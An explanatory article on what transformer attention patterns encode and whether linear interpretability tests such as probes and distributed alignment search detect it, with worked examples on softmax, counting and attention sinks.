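# What information attention patterns encode, and whether linear interpretability tests detect it

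## What is an attention pattern, and what is a linear interchange test?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, represents a text as a sequence of positions, each with a vector of numbers. Attention is the part of the network that moves information between positions. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much information each position receives from itself and from each earlier position.

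Interpretability researchers try to find out what information a network holds and which of it affects the output, and many of their tests examine the network's vectors. A researcher looks for a fixed direction along which some property varies, such as the sentiment of a film review, then either reads the value along that direction or overwrites it to see whether the output changes accordingly. A linear interchange test overwrites part of a vector that the network computed for one text with the same part of a vector that it computed for another. Attention patterns and vectors are different kinds of object, so a test on vectors may not detect information that acts through the attention weights.

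### One attention head, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer for translation (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017). Most language models now use a reduced version that only predicts the next piece of a text. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words), one to a position. Each token has a starting vector, called its embedding. Layers change the vector at a position only by adding their results to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers pass information through it. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block treats every position separately, so information moves between positions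 only through attention.

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. The 2017 model had eight per block, and each head worked with vectors of 64 numbers that it derived from a residual stream of 512. A head starts from the residual vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value vector:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

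The query of the reading position and the key of a position that it might read from give the attention score, here with $d_k$ for the length of the two vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products would push the next step into a region where the network hardly learns. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into the attention pattern:

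$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The weights of one reading position are all positive and sum to one. The sum covers only positions up to $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. In practice, the network sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The head output is the value vectors averaged with these weights, $o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps this output back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds the result to the stream.

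As an example, we can compute attention for the third position in a three-token text. Its query is (2, 1, 0, 1), so $d_k$ is 4 and each dot product is divided by $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The value vectors have only two entries to keep the sums short.

| Position | Key | Dot product | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
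| 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (−1, 0) |

The head output at position 3 is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (−1, 0), which is (0.575, 0.245). The full pattern has two more rows. The row for position 2 has weights for positions 1 and 2, and the row for position 1 has a single weight of 1 because position 1 can read only from itself.

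### Where a head reads and what it copies

Queries and keys settle where a head reads. Values and the output matrix settle what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable, and the algebra bears this out. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only ever act together, as one matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, and so do $W_V$ and $W_O$, as $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. What the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ is then

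$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad \text{with scores} \quad s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

In the example, suppose only the key at position 2 changes, to (2, 1, 0, 1). Its dot product with the query rises to 6 and its score to 3. The weights become 0.259, 0.705 and 0.035, and the output moves from (0.575, 0.245) to (0.224, 0.705), because the head now mixes the same three value vectors in different proportions. If instead the keys keep their original values and the value vector at position 1 is doubled, the pattern does not change, but the output becomes (1.240, 0.245). A weight alone therefore does not determine how much a position contributes, since a large weight on a short value vector adds little.

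Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a network is run once to record every head's attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. If the network has only attention layers, and we ignore the normalisation that real transformers apply before each block, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. This is because the only non-linear part of attention is the computation of the pattern.

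The separation also limits what a single head can do, as the same researchers found in small trained networks. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". The head's attention to "keep" can depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", but the head copies the same information from "keep" in both cases.

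In a network with more than one layer, earlier heads can affect later ones. An early head adds its output to the residual stream, and a later head computes its queries, keys and values from the sum. If the early output enters through the later head's values, the two heads together behave like one longer-range head. Elhage and colleagues point out that the pair can't be reduced to one head when the output enters through the queries or keys, because it then changes the later head's attention pattern. A quantity in the residual stream can therefore change the network's answer just by changing where a later head reads, even if no head copies that quantity.

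### Reading a direction: the linear probe

The simplest linear test is the probe. A researcher collects activation vectors $h$ from many texts at one site (one layer and one position) and labels each with the property of interest. The researcher then fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, without changing the network, so that the sign of $w \cdot h + b$ predicts the label. If the probe predicts the label well on new texts, the property varies along the fixed direction $w$.

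A linear probe's accuracy depends on how the researcher defines the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. On the same network, probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. A researcher who tried only the first definition would have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

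An accurate probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to produce as many response tokens as they had seen demonstration tokens. In one recurrent network with a state of twenty neurons, the activity of two neurons visibly followed the running count. The researchers copied both neurons' activity from one sequence into another. If those neurons had carried the count, the network should have continued from the first sequence's count, but it did so in only about 40 per cent of trials.

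### Swapping part of a vector: the interchange intervention

This kind of copying is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a source text and stores an activation. The researcher then runs the network on another text, the base, replaces the network's own value with the stored one, and continues the computation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats this operation as the common core of a wide range of interpretability methods.

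The test compares the network's output with a prediction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, for a network that has learned to repeat a sequence. The base sequence is "X d Y c" and the source sequence is "b 4 a 1". If the researcher has found the parts of the vector that store the first and third items, then replacing those parts of the base vector with the same parts of the source vector should make the network print "b d a c". This prediction comes from the proposed causal model, a small program with four slots that each hold one item.

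Whole-state patching replaces the entire vector at a site, so it involves no learning and no choice of parts. It shows whether anything at that site matters to the output. To show that the site encodes a particular variable, the researcher has to swap that variable and leave the others in place. Single neurons are a poor guide to where the variable is, because the residual stream has no preferred set of axes. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating it, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour.

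Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, drew the consequence and let the method look for the axes. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, rotates both vectors, swaps some coordinates of the rotated vectors, and rotates the result back:

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big((I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

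Here $R$ is a rotation matrix and $D$ a diagonal matrix with a one for every coordinate to swap and a zero for every coordinate to keep. Multiplying out gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture:

$$h^{*} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{-1} D R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

DAS adds to the base vector only the part of the difference between the two runs' vectors that lies in one linear subspace. When the diagonal entries of $D$ are all 1, this is the same as patching the whole state.

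To learn the rotation $R$, the researcher freezes the network, assembles pairs of base and source texts, uses the causal model to compute the expected answer after each swap, and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent so that the network's answers match the expected ones as often as possible. In the original method, the researcher also chooses by hand how many coordinates to swap. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number along with the rotation.

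### Scoring the swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the causal model.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method on a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons, $H_1$ and $H_2$, hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if $H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$ is above zero.

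| Input | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The proposed causal model has one variable for each input and joins them by "and". Suppose $H_1$ stores the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable gives the causal model two ones, so it predicts "true". After the same swap, the network has 0.60 from the source and 0.94 from the base, which leaves −0.26 after the subtraction, so it outputs "false". The network and the causal model agree on the other fifteen of the sixteen possible pairs, so IIA is 15/16, or about 94 per cent.

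That score looks better than it is, because a swap with no effect would leave the base answer unchanged, and the base answer matches the prediction in twelve of the sixteen pairs. An IIA means little without knowing what a swap with no effect would score on the same pairs.

We now rotate the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees before the swap. The base vector (−0.34, 0.94) becomes (0, 1) and the source vector (0.60, 1.28) becomes (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true". The output matches the expected answer for all sixteen pairs. The network encodes the two inputs along separate directions, which are rotated 20 degrees from the neuron axes.

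The rotation can improve results a lot on larger networks. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to classify whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They proposed a causal model with one variable for the equality of each pair. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search through groups of neurons and about 0.50 for chance. In the third layer, DAS reached only 0.53, so a result applies only to the site tested.

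Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what the subspace contains. In a second experiment, the researchers further trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into one part that encoded the identity of the first word and another that encoded the identity of the second. The network had stored the two words at that site and still had to compute the relation between them.

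Later variants of DAS allow more general transformations than a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, where the transformation, or alignment map, can be any learned invertible function. Grant and colleagues replaced the rotation with a general invertible linear map, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it. IIA rose above 95 per cent in recurrent networks where the rotation had done poorly. But it rose that high for two conceptually different counting programs, so the more flexible map also made it harder to tell which program described the network.

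### Why linear tests are attractive

Probes and DAS are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In the classic example from word embeddings, adding a fixed "male to female" vector to the vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes one version of the hypothesis as $h = \sum_i c_i$, where the hidden state $h$ is the sum of a separate vector $c_i$ for each concept $C_i$ that is present. If that holds and the vectors of different concepts lie in orthogonal subspaces, then swapping one subspace exchanges one concept and changes nothing else.

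The architecture makes the idea somewhat plausible. Every head and every feed-forward block first multiplies the normalised residual vector by a fixed matrix, which amounts to reading it along fixed directions. The next component can therefore immediately pick up information that lies along a direction. Linear tests are also simple and need little compute. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the name of the hypothesis in 2023 and 447 in 2025. On their reading, a substantial fraction of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools.

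The linear representation hypothesis has a weak form, that models represent some concepts as directions, and a strong form, that they represent all concepts this way. The weak form has plenty of evidence, including the linear representations of sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books that Lee and colleagues list. It is enough for interpreting a successful linear test, but concluding from a failed test that the information is absent requires the strong form. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues that store items by magnitude. Two much-cited theoretical analyses of why linear structure arises don't close this gap, because, as Lee and colleagues observe, they apply only to the last layer of a language model, whereas researchers use linear tests at every depth.

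### Weights between positions, tests at positions

Attention adds a difficulty separate from the shape of any one representation. A probe or a DAS swap acts on the vector at one site, meaning one layer and one position, but an attention weight depends on a pair of positions. Its score, $x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}$, combines the vectors at both positions, and the softmax then normalizes it against the scores of all the other positions the query can attend to. To raise the weight on position $j$, the query would have to move in the direction of the key at $j$ minus the average of all the keys under the current weights, and this direction changes from one text to the next. The pattern also never enters the residual stream, which receives only the weighted average that the pattern produces. Researchers can intervene on the weights directly by giving a head the pattern from another run, but standard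 probes and DAS do not.

In the three-token example, changing the key at position 2 shifted the attention weights at position 3 from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.259, 0.705, 0.035), but the residual vector that the head read at position 3 stayed exactly the same. No test of that vector could distinguish the two cases. A test at position 3 could first detect the change in the head's output, and only to the extent that the new weights alter that output.

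## What can a softmax attention pattern encode?

The softmax discards some of the information in the attention scores, which limits how much a shift in the attention weights, like the one in the three-token example, can convey.

### Only differences between scores matter

Adding a constant $c$ to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, because the factor $e^c$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}} = A_{ij}$$

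The example's scores (2, 1, 0) and the scores (12, 11, 10) both give the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The weights do preserve the difference between any two scores:

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{il}} = s_{ij} - s_{il}$$

Position 1 scores 1 higher than position 2, so its weight is $e$ (about 2.72) times as large. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, removes the arbitrary constant by subtracting each row's mean score, which turns (2, 1, 0) into (1, 0, −1). These centred scores contain the same information as the weights, since either determines the other.

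Changing a query therefore does not affect the pattern if it raises every position's score equally. The query's dimension also limits how the pattern can vary. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the last row has 999 independent score differences, but a 64-dimensional query can vary them in at most 64 independent ways. Trained heads seem to use even fewer. In the language models that Lee tested on texts of 256 tokens, 20 components accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in the centred scores.

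### Choice, sharpness and proportion

A pattern can pick out one position. If that position's score is higher by $m$ than the scores of $n-1$ others, which are all equal, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-m}}$$

A lead of 5 gives the highest-scoring position a weight of 0.943 among 10 positions but only 0.129 among 1,000. A weight of 0.943 among 1,000 positions requires a lead of about 9.7, so a head that picks out single positions in long texts needs larger scores. The other positions never get a weight of exactly zero. Theoretical work often replaces the softmax with a "hardmax", which puts all the weight on the highest score and splits it evenly if several positions tie.

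A pattern can also vary in how sharp the choice is. Lengthening a query without changing its direction multiplies all its scores by the same factor, which increases the differences between them:

| Query length | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| half | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |
| original | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| double | (4, 2, 0) | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |

The weight on the first position can vary continuously while the order of the positions stays the same. With two positions, that weight can take any value between 0 and 1, so even a single row of the attention pattern can encode a continuous quantity.

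When an attention head gives every position the same score, its output can encode a proportion. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), a theoretical paper on which counting programs a transformer can run, sets the query and key matrices to zero, so every score is zero and the head averages the value vectors over all positions it can see. If one entry of the value vector is 1 at every "a" and 0 elsewhere, that entry of the head's output is the share of "a" among those positions.

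The same head can output the shares of all token types at once if each type has its own direction. For the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", the output would be 4/9 for "a", 2/9 each for "b" and "c", and 1/9 for "d". *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this works perfectly if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are token types. With at least twice as many types as dimensions, the directions overlap, and for some sequences of length $n$ the error in the count is at least of order $\sqrt{n}$.

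A softmax attention pattern can't express that no position is relevant, because its weights must sum to one. According to Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained models usually put the unwanted weight on the first token and learn to make that token's value vector small.

### Why the count disappears

Suppose a head gives equal weight to every token that matches its query and almost none to the rest. With $n$ matching tokens, each has a weight of $1/n$. If they all have the same value vector, the head outputs that vector whatever $n$ is, because the $n$ weights add up to 1. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (Ouellette, Pfister and Jud, 2023) gives this as the reason why the simple method of counting identical items by attending to them all and adding them up fails once a softmax normalises the weights.

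The problem remains when the other tokens also get some weight. Take the sequences "10" and "1100", and a head in which a zero scores 1 with every zero and 0 with every one. In "10", the zero puts 0.731 of its weight on itself and 0.269 on the one. In "1100", each zero puts 0.366 on each of the two zeros and 0.134 on each of the two ones. The total weights on zeros and ones are again 0.731 and 0.269 (up to rounding), so the head output is the same. The individual weights have halved, so the pattern still depends on the count, but the network passes on only the weighted average.

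Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that later layers cannot repair this. After the first layer, all zeros share one vector and all ones share another, and these two vectors are the same for "10" as for "1100". The same argument then applies to the second layer and every later one. The feed-forward blocks don't help, because they process each position separately.

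The proposition applies only to a transformer with neither positional encodings nor causal attention, so the network has no information about position, and every token can read every other, including later ones. The wording, "without positional encodings and a causal attention mechanism", may suggest that attention is causal, but the surrounding text makes clear that "without" applies to both. The proof also uses sequences with only two types of token and no special token at the start.

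In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) showed that, for any number of token types, a transformer without positional encodings gives the same output for any two sequences with the same proportion of each token type. Their proof holds for the softmax and for every other normalisation that divides a positive function of each score by the sum of that function over all positions. Such a network can determine whether a text has more a's than b's, because that depends only on the proportions, but it cannot determine whether the number of a's is even.

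A causal mask changes this from the second layer on. In the first layer, the last token of "1100" still attends to the whole sequence and gets the same average as the last token of "10". But the third token attends only to "110", and no token in the shorter sequence gets that mixture, so the second layer can in principle distinguish the two sequences. *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (2020) proves that transformers with a mask and no positional encodings are Turing-complete, meaning they can in theory carry out any algorithm. The mask does not help with "11" and "1111", because every position in both sequences averages identical vectors at every layer.

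The proposition therefore does not show that language models cannot count, since they have a causal mask and most also have positional information. Barbero and colleagues argue, however, that both features make counting hard to learn, because the network's vectors then depend on the order of the tokens even though the count does not. The number of possible orders grows factorially with the length of the text.

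### How an anchor token restores the count

Many models begin every text with a special beginning-of-sequence token. It can act as an anchor: a token that occurs exactly once, whatever the text contains. Suppose the anchor and $n$ matching tokens all have the same score, and the remaining tokens score so low that their weights are negligible. The anchor then gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n\,e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1+n}$$

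| Matching tokens | Weight on the anchor | Total weight on the matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This is consistent with the result of Pérez and colleagues. If two texts each have one anchor and contain all token types in the same proportions, the anchor makes up the same share of both, so they have the same length and the same number of each token type.

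The rest of the network can use the count only if it reaches the head output. If the anchor's value vector has a component along a direction in which the other value vectors have none, the output along that direction is proportional to $1/(1+n)$. A related mechanism, used in OpenAI's gpt-oss, replaces the anchor token with a learned constant in the softmax denominator. Wang describes the constant as the contribution of a phantom position with a value vector of zero. If the phantom has the same score as the matching tokens, the matching tokens have a total weight of $n/(1+n)$, so the count affects the length of the head output.

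In both cases the network gets a fraction that it has to convert into a count, but some uses don't need the conversion. In *Counting Like Transformers*, a head with uniform attention and a start token computes $C/(i+1)$ at position $i$, where $C$ is the number of matching tokens so far, and a second entry holds $1/(i+1)$. A later block can check whether $C$ is at least 3 by testing whether the first number is at least three times the second.

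Outputting the count itself as a single number requires a larger network. Yehudai and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer that recovers the count from an attention weight proportional to the count's reciprocal. They prove that the width of the feed-forward block must grow in proportion to the length of the text, because the block has to approximate $1/x$ closely enough to separate neighbouring counts. The attention scores must also grow with the logarithm of the length, or the many non-matching tokens would together receive too much weight.

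Neighbouring counts also become harder to separate as they grow. Going from 9 to 10 matching tokens lowers the anchor's weight from 0.1 to 0.091, but going from 99 to 100 lowers it only from 0.0100 to 0.0099. Barbero and colleagues found a similar loss of resolution when they asked Google's Gemma 7B language model to count the 1s in a string of 1s. At a length of around 50, adding another 1 changed the final vector by little more than the rounding error of the number format. Their explanation applies to softmax averages over long repetitive texts in general, and they did not trace the effect to an anchor weight.

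### Counting in small trained transformers

The clearest evidence that networks learn to count with an anchor comes from Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová's *Counting in Small Transformers* (2025). They trained one-layer networks to report, for every token in a sequence, how often that token occurs. For the input "A B D D B B", the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. In the main experiments, each sequence had 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32. The networks had no positional encodings and no causal mask, so without an anchor they met the conditions of the proposition.

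The researchers compared three ways of mixing information between positions: a learned matrix that was the same for every input, ordinary attention, and attention with a beginning-of-sequence token. They trained each with and without a softmax. A feed-forward block with one hidden layer then classified the mixed vector as one of the possible counts. They varied the number of hidden neurons and the embedding dimension from 1 to 128, and trained each combination five times.

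With softmax attention and the anchor, one hidden neuron is enough in theory, provided that the embeddings have at least 32 dimensions. Behrens and colleagues prove this by writing down suitable weights. Each letter has its own direction, and the anchor's embedding is the sum of all the letters' embeddings, so it has the same dot product with every letter as that letter has with itself. Different letters have a dot product of 0. If the letter at the reading position occurs $k$ times among the 10 tokens, the anchor's weight is

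$$\frac{e}{(k+1)\,e + (10-k)}$$

The non-matching letters now receive a noticeable share of the attention, so the weights are 0.188, 0.139 and 0.096 for $k$ = 1, 4 and 9, instead of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. They still fall with every additional occurrence. The hidden neuron's only input is this weight, and each possible count has its own output, which is a linear function of the neuron's value. With suitable slopes, the output for each count is the highest in the range that belongs to that count. The network can therefore identify the count without computing a reciprocal, but it needs a separate output for every count.

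Training produced a similar solution. The best network with two hidden neurons, softmax attention and an anchor had embeddings of length 45 and reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. Its weight on the anchor varied with how often a letter occurred. To check that the feed-forward block used this weight, the researchers gave it artificial mixtures of the anchor's embedding and two letters' embeddings. The predicted count changed with the amount of anchor in the mixture and did not depend on which letters they used. This is good evidence about the mechanism, although it comes from one network selected for its accuracy.

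Unlike the hand-written network, the trained network had comparatively low attention weights between identical letters and high weights between different ones. Replacing a different letter with a matching one then lowers the sum in the softmax denominator, so the anchor's weight should rise with the count instead of falling. A researcher who looked only for a weight close to $1/(1+n)$ would miss this relationship.

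Without the anchor, softmax attention came close to 100 per cent accuracy only when both the embeddings and the hidden layer had a size of at least 32. To count with a single neuron, the network needs one direction along which the attention output varies with the count, whichever letter is being counted. A component shared by all the letters' embeddings can't provide this, again because the weights sum to one, so its average is the same for every sequence. The count instead changes how much of the average comes from the letter's own embedding, which lies along a different direction for each letter. The feed-forward block therefore needs one neuron per letter, 32 in all. Without a softmax, the weights don't have to sum to one, so the network could count with one neuron even without an anchor.

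The solution with 32 neurons also relies on the fixed length of the sequences. When every sequence has 10 tokens, a proportion determines the count. Ouellette and colleagues trained a standard one-layer transformer to count the cells of each colour in grids of one to 36 cells, where the same proportion can correspond to different counts. Its accuracy stayed between 25 and 32 per cent on all the grid sizes they tested. A version without the softmax or layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, was correct on every grid. The two versions also had different feed-forward blocks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the softmax. But when Ouellette and colleagues put layer normalisation back into the attention block and left the softmax out, accuracy on grids of 36 cells was still 99.97 per cent. It dropped to about 30 per cent on grids of 225 cells, so layer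 normalisation mainly reduced accuracy on grids larger than those in training.

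## What do the attention patterns of trained language models reveal?

The counting networks of Behrens and colleagues had a single task, so the researchers could check what the weight on the anchor meant. A language model has hundreds of heads and handles many tasks, and its attention patterns are unlabeled. Researchers have long interpreted these patterns anyway because they are easy to display. Shading each word by its weight seems to show which words produced the answer.

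### The dispute of 2019

In 2019, two groups tested whether such pictures are reliable, mostly using text classifiers in which a recurrent network reads the text and attention averages the network's states. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient of the output with respect to that word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation with the gradient was only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then changed the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. For many texts, they also found very different weights that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was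 effectively the same.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set individual attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in 84 to 90 per cent of the test texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. They also removed weights one after another until the class changed. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, ranking the weights by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking them by size. In models without an encoder, ranking by size worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. An encoder mixes information from several words into each state, so a high weight on the state at one word need not mean that the word itself was important.

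Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked on all four datasets they tried, although the weights could not differ as much as in the separate searches.

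Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the attention weights as a fixed guide for a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights therefore contained useful information about the words. On one of two medical datasets, however, the alternative weights worked just as well. They concluded that attention can give an explanation that makes sense to a reader, but that researchers should be cautious about treating it as the only faithful account of how the model reached its prediction.

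Some of the alternative weights exist for a simple algebraic reason. In the three-token example, the head output determines the three weights, but with a fourth token, different sets of weights could give the same output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) reduces the original and alternative weights to their "efficient" part, the part that matters for the prediction, and finds that the results are close. Alternatives may also be easier to find in classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

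### Predicting, causing and explaining

An attention pattern predicts a property of the output if knowing the pattern lets a researcher guess that property better than chance. It causes an output if changing only the pattern, with the value vectors held fixed, changes that output. To explain the output, a researcher also needs an account of what the head responds to and what it copies, and that account must hold for new texts. Behrens and colleagues come close to such an explanation for their best counting network by linking the anchor's weight to both the count and the predicted answer.

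*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) argues that looking at patterns gives only correlational evidence and that researchers need to intervene on heads to establish causes. The usual intervention sets a head's entire output to zero. This can underestimate a head's importance, because if two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect while removing both has a large one. Zeroing the output also removes the value vectors together with the pattern, so a large effect shows that the head matters but not that its pattern does. A pattern patch tests the pattern separately by swapping only the attention weights.

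### Predicting errors in code completions

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tested how well attention patterns predict a model's mistakes. They used the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2, a language model for code. The models had to fill in missing parts of Java files, such as a variable name, an operator or the end of a line.

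Each input had 256 tokens, so each head's attention pattern is a 256-by-256 grid of weights, and an image network can process it like a greyscale image. The researchers trained such a network, called AP-MAE, to reconstruct these grids from half of their patches. They first took the logarithm of the weights, because a few tokens receive most of the weight and would otherwise dominate the training. They trained AP-MAE on 72 million patterns, all from correct completions, and its encoder turns each pattern into a list of 512 numbers.

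The researchers then grouped each head's patterns into clusters by similarity. They used a classifier built from decision trees to predict whether the completion was correct, giving it only one cluster label per head, or 720 labels for the smallest model and 1,920 for the largest. Each task had 10,000 examples, half of them correct, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

The classifier did best on line endings in the largest model, at just over 70 per cent. For variable names, true-or-false values and strings, it stayed between 55 and 60 per cent, about the same as for randomly chosen stretches of code. The patterns therefore contain some information about correctness, but for most tasks this method can't extract much. The cluster labels discard detail, so the full patterns could contain more. But the main experiments did not compare the classifier with a simpler predictor, such as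 the probability that the model gave its own completion, so we don't know whether the patterns add anything to that.

Katzy and colleagues next used the classifier to choose which heads to remove. They ranked the heads by how strongly their clusters pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect", and set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero. Each test used 1,000 completions that had been correct and 1,000 that had been wrong. For line endings in the largest model, removing a few heads raised the number of correct completions by up to 271, or 13.6 per cent of the 2,000, which matches the gain given in the paper's abstract. For strings, the largest gain was 112, in the smallest model. Half of the test completions were wrong by design, so the gain on ordinary code could be quite different.

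Removing more heads caused a sudden collapse in which every correct completion became wrong and no wrong one became correct. In the smallest model, this happened for strings after the researchers removed 200 of the heads that pointed to "correct", or 100 of those that pointed to "incorrect". For line endings, they had to remove twice as many. Removing random heads caused only a gradual decline, so the ranking found heads that matter.

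But the ranking does not show what is wrong in the failed completions. Removing a few heads from either end of the ranking helped, even when the classifier associated those heads' patterns with correct completions. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete and that removing some heads settles the competition, but they have not tested this. Because they removed each head's entire output, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the patterns from that of the value vectors.

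### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are positions that receive a large share of the attention weight from many positions, even when they have little to do with the meaning of the text. In language models, the sink is often the first token, where heads can put excess weight. But a sink could also hold information that many positions use, and the attention pattern looks the same in both cases.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, separate these cases by looking at the value vectors. Suppose a sink $s$ has a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ and no value vector is longer than $V$. The other positions then add at most $\varepsilon V$ to the head output. If the whole output is no longer than $\delta$, the sink's own value vector must be short:

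$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For example, suppose a sink receives 95 per cent of the attention weight, no value vector is longer than 1, and the output is no longer than 0.05. The sink's value vector then has a length of at most about 0.105. A sink that broadcasts content instead has a value vector of ordinary length, and all positions that read from it receive nearly the same vector, scaled by the weight they give it.

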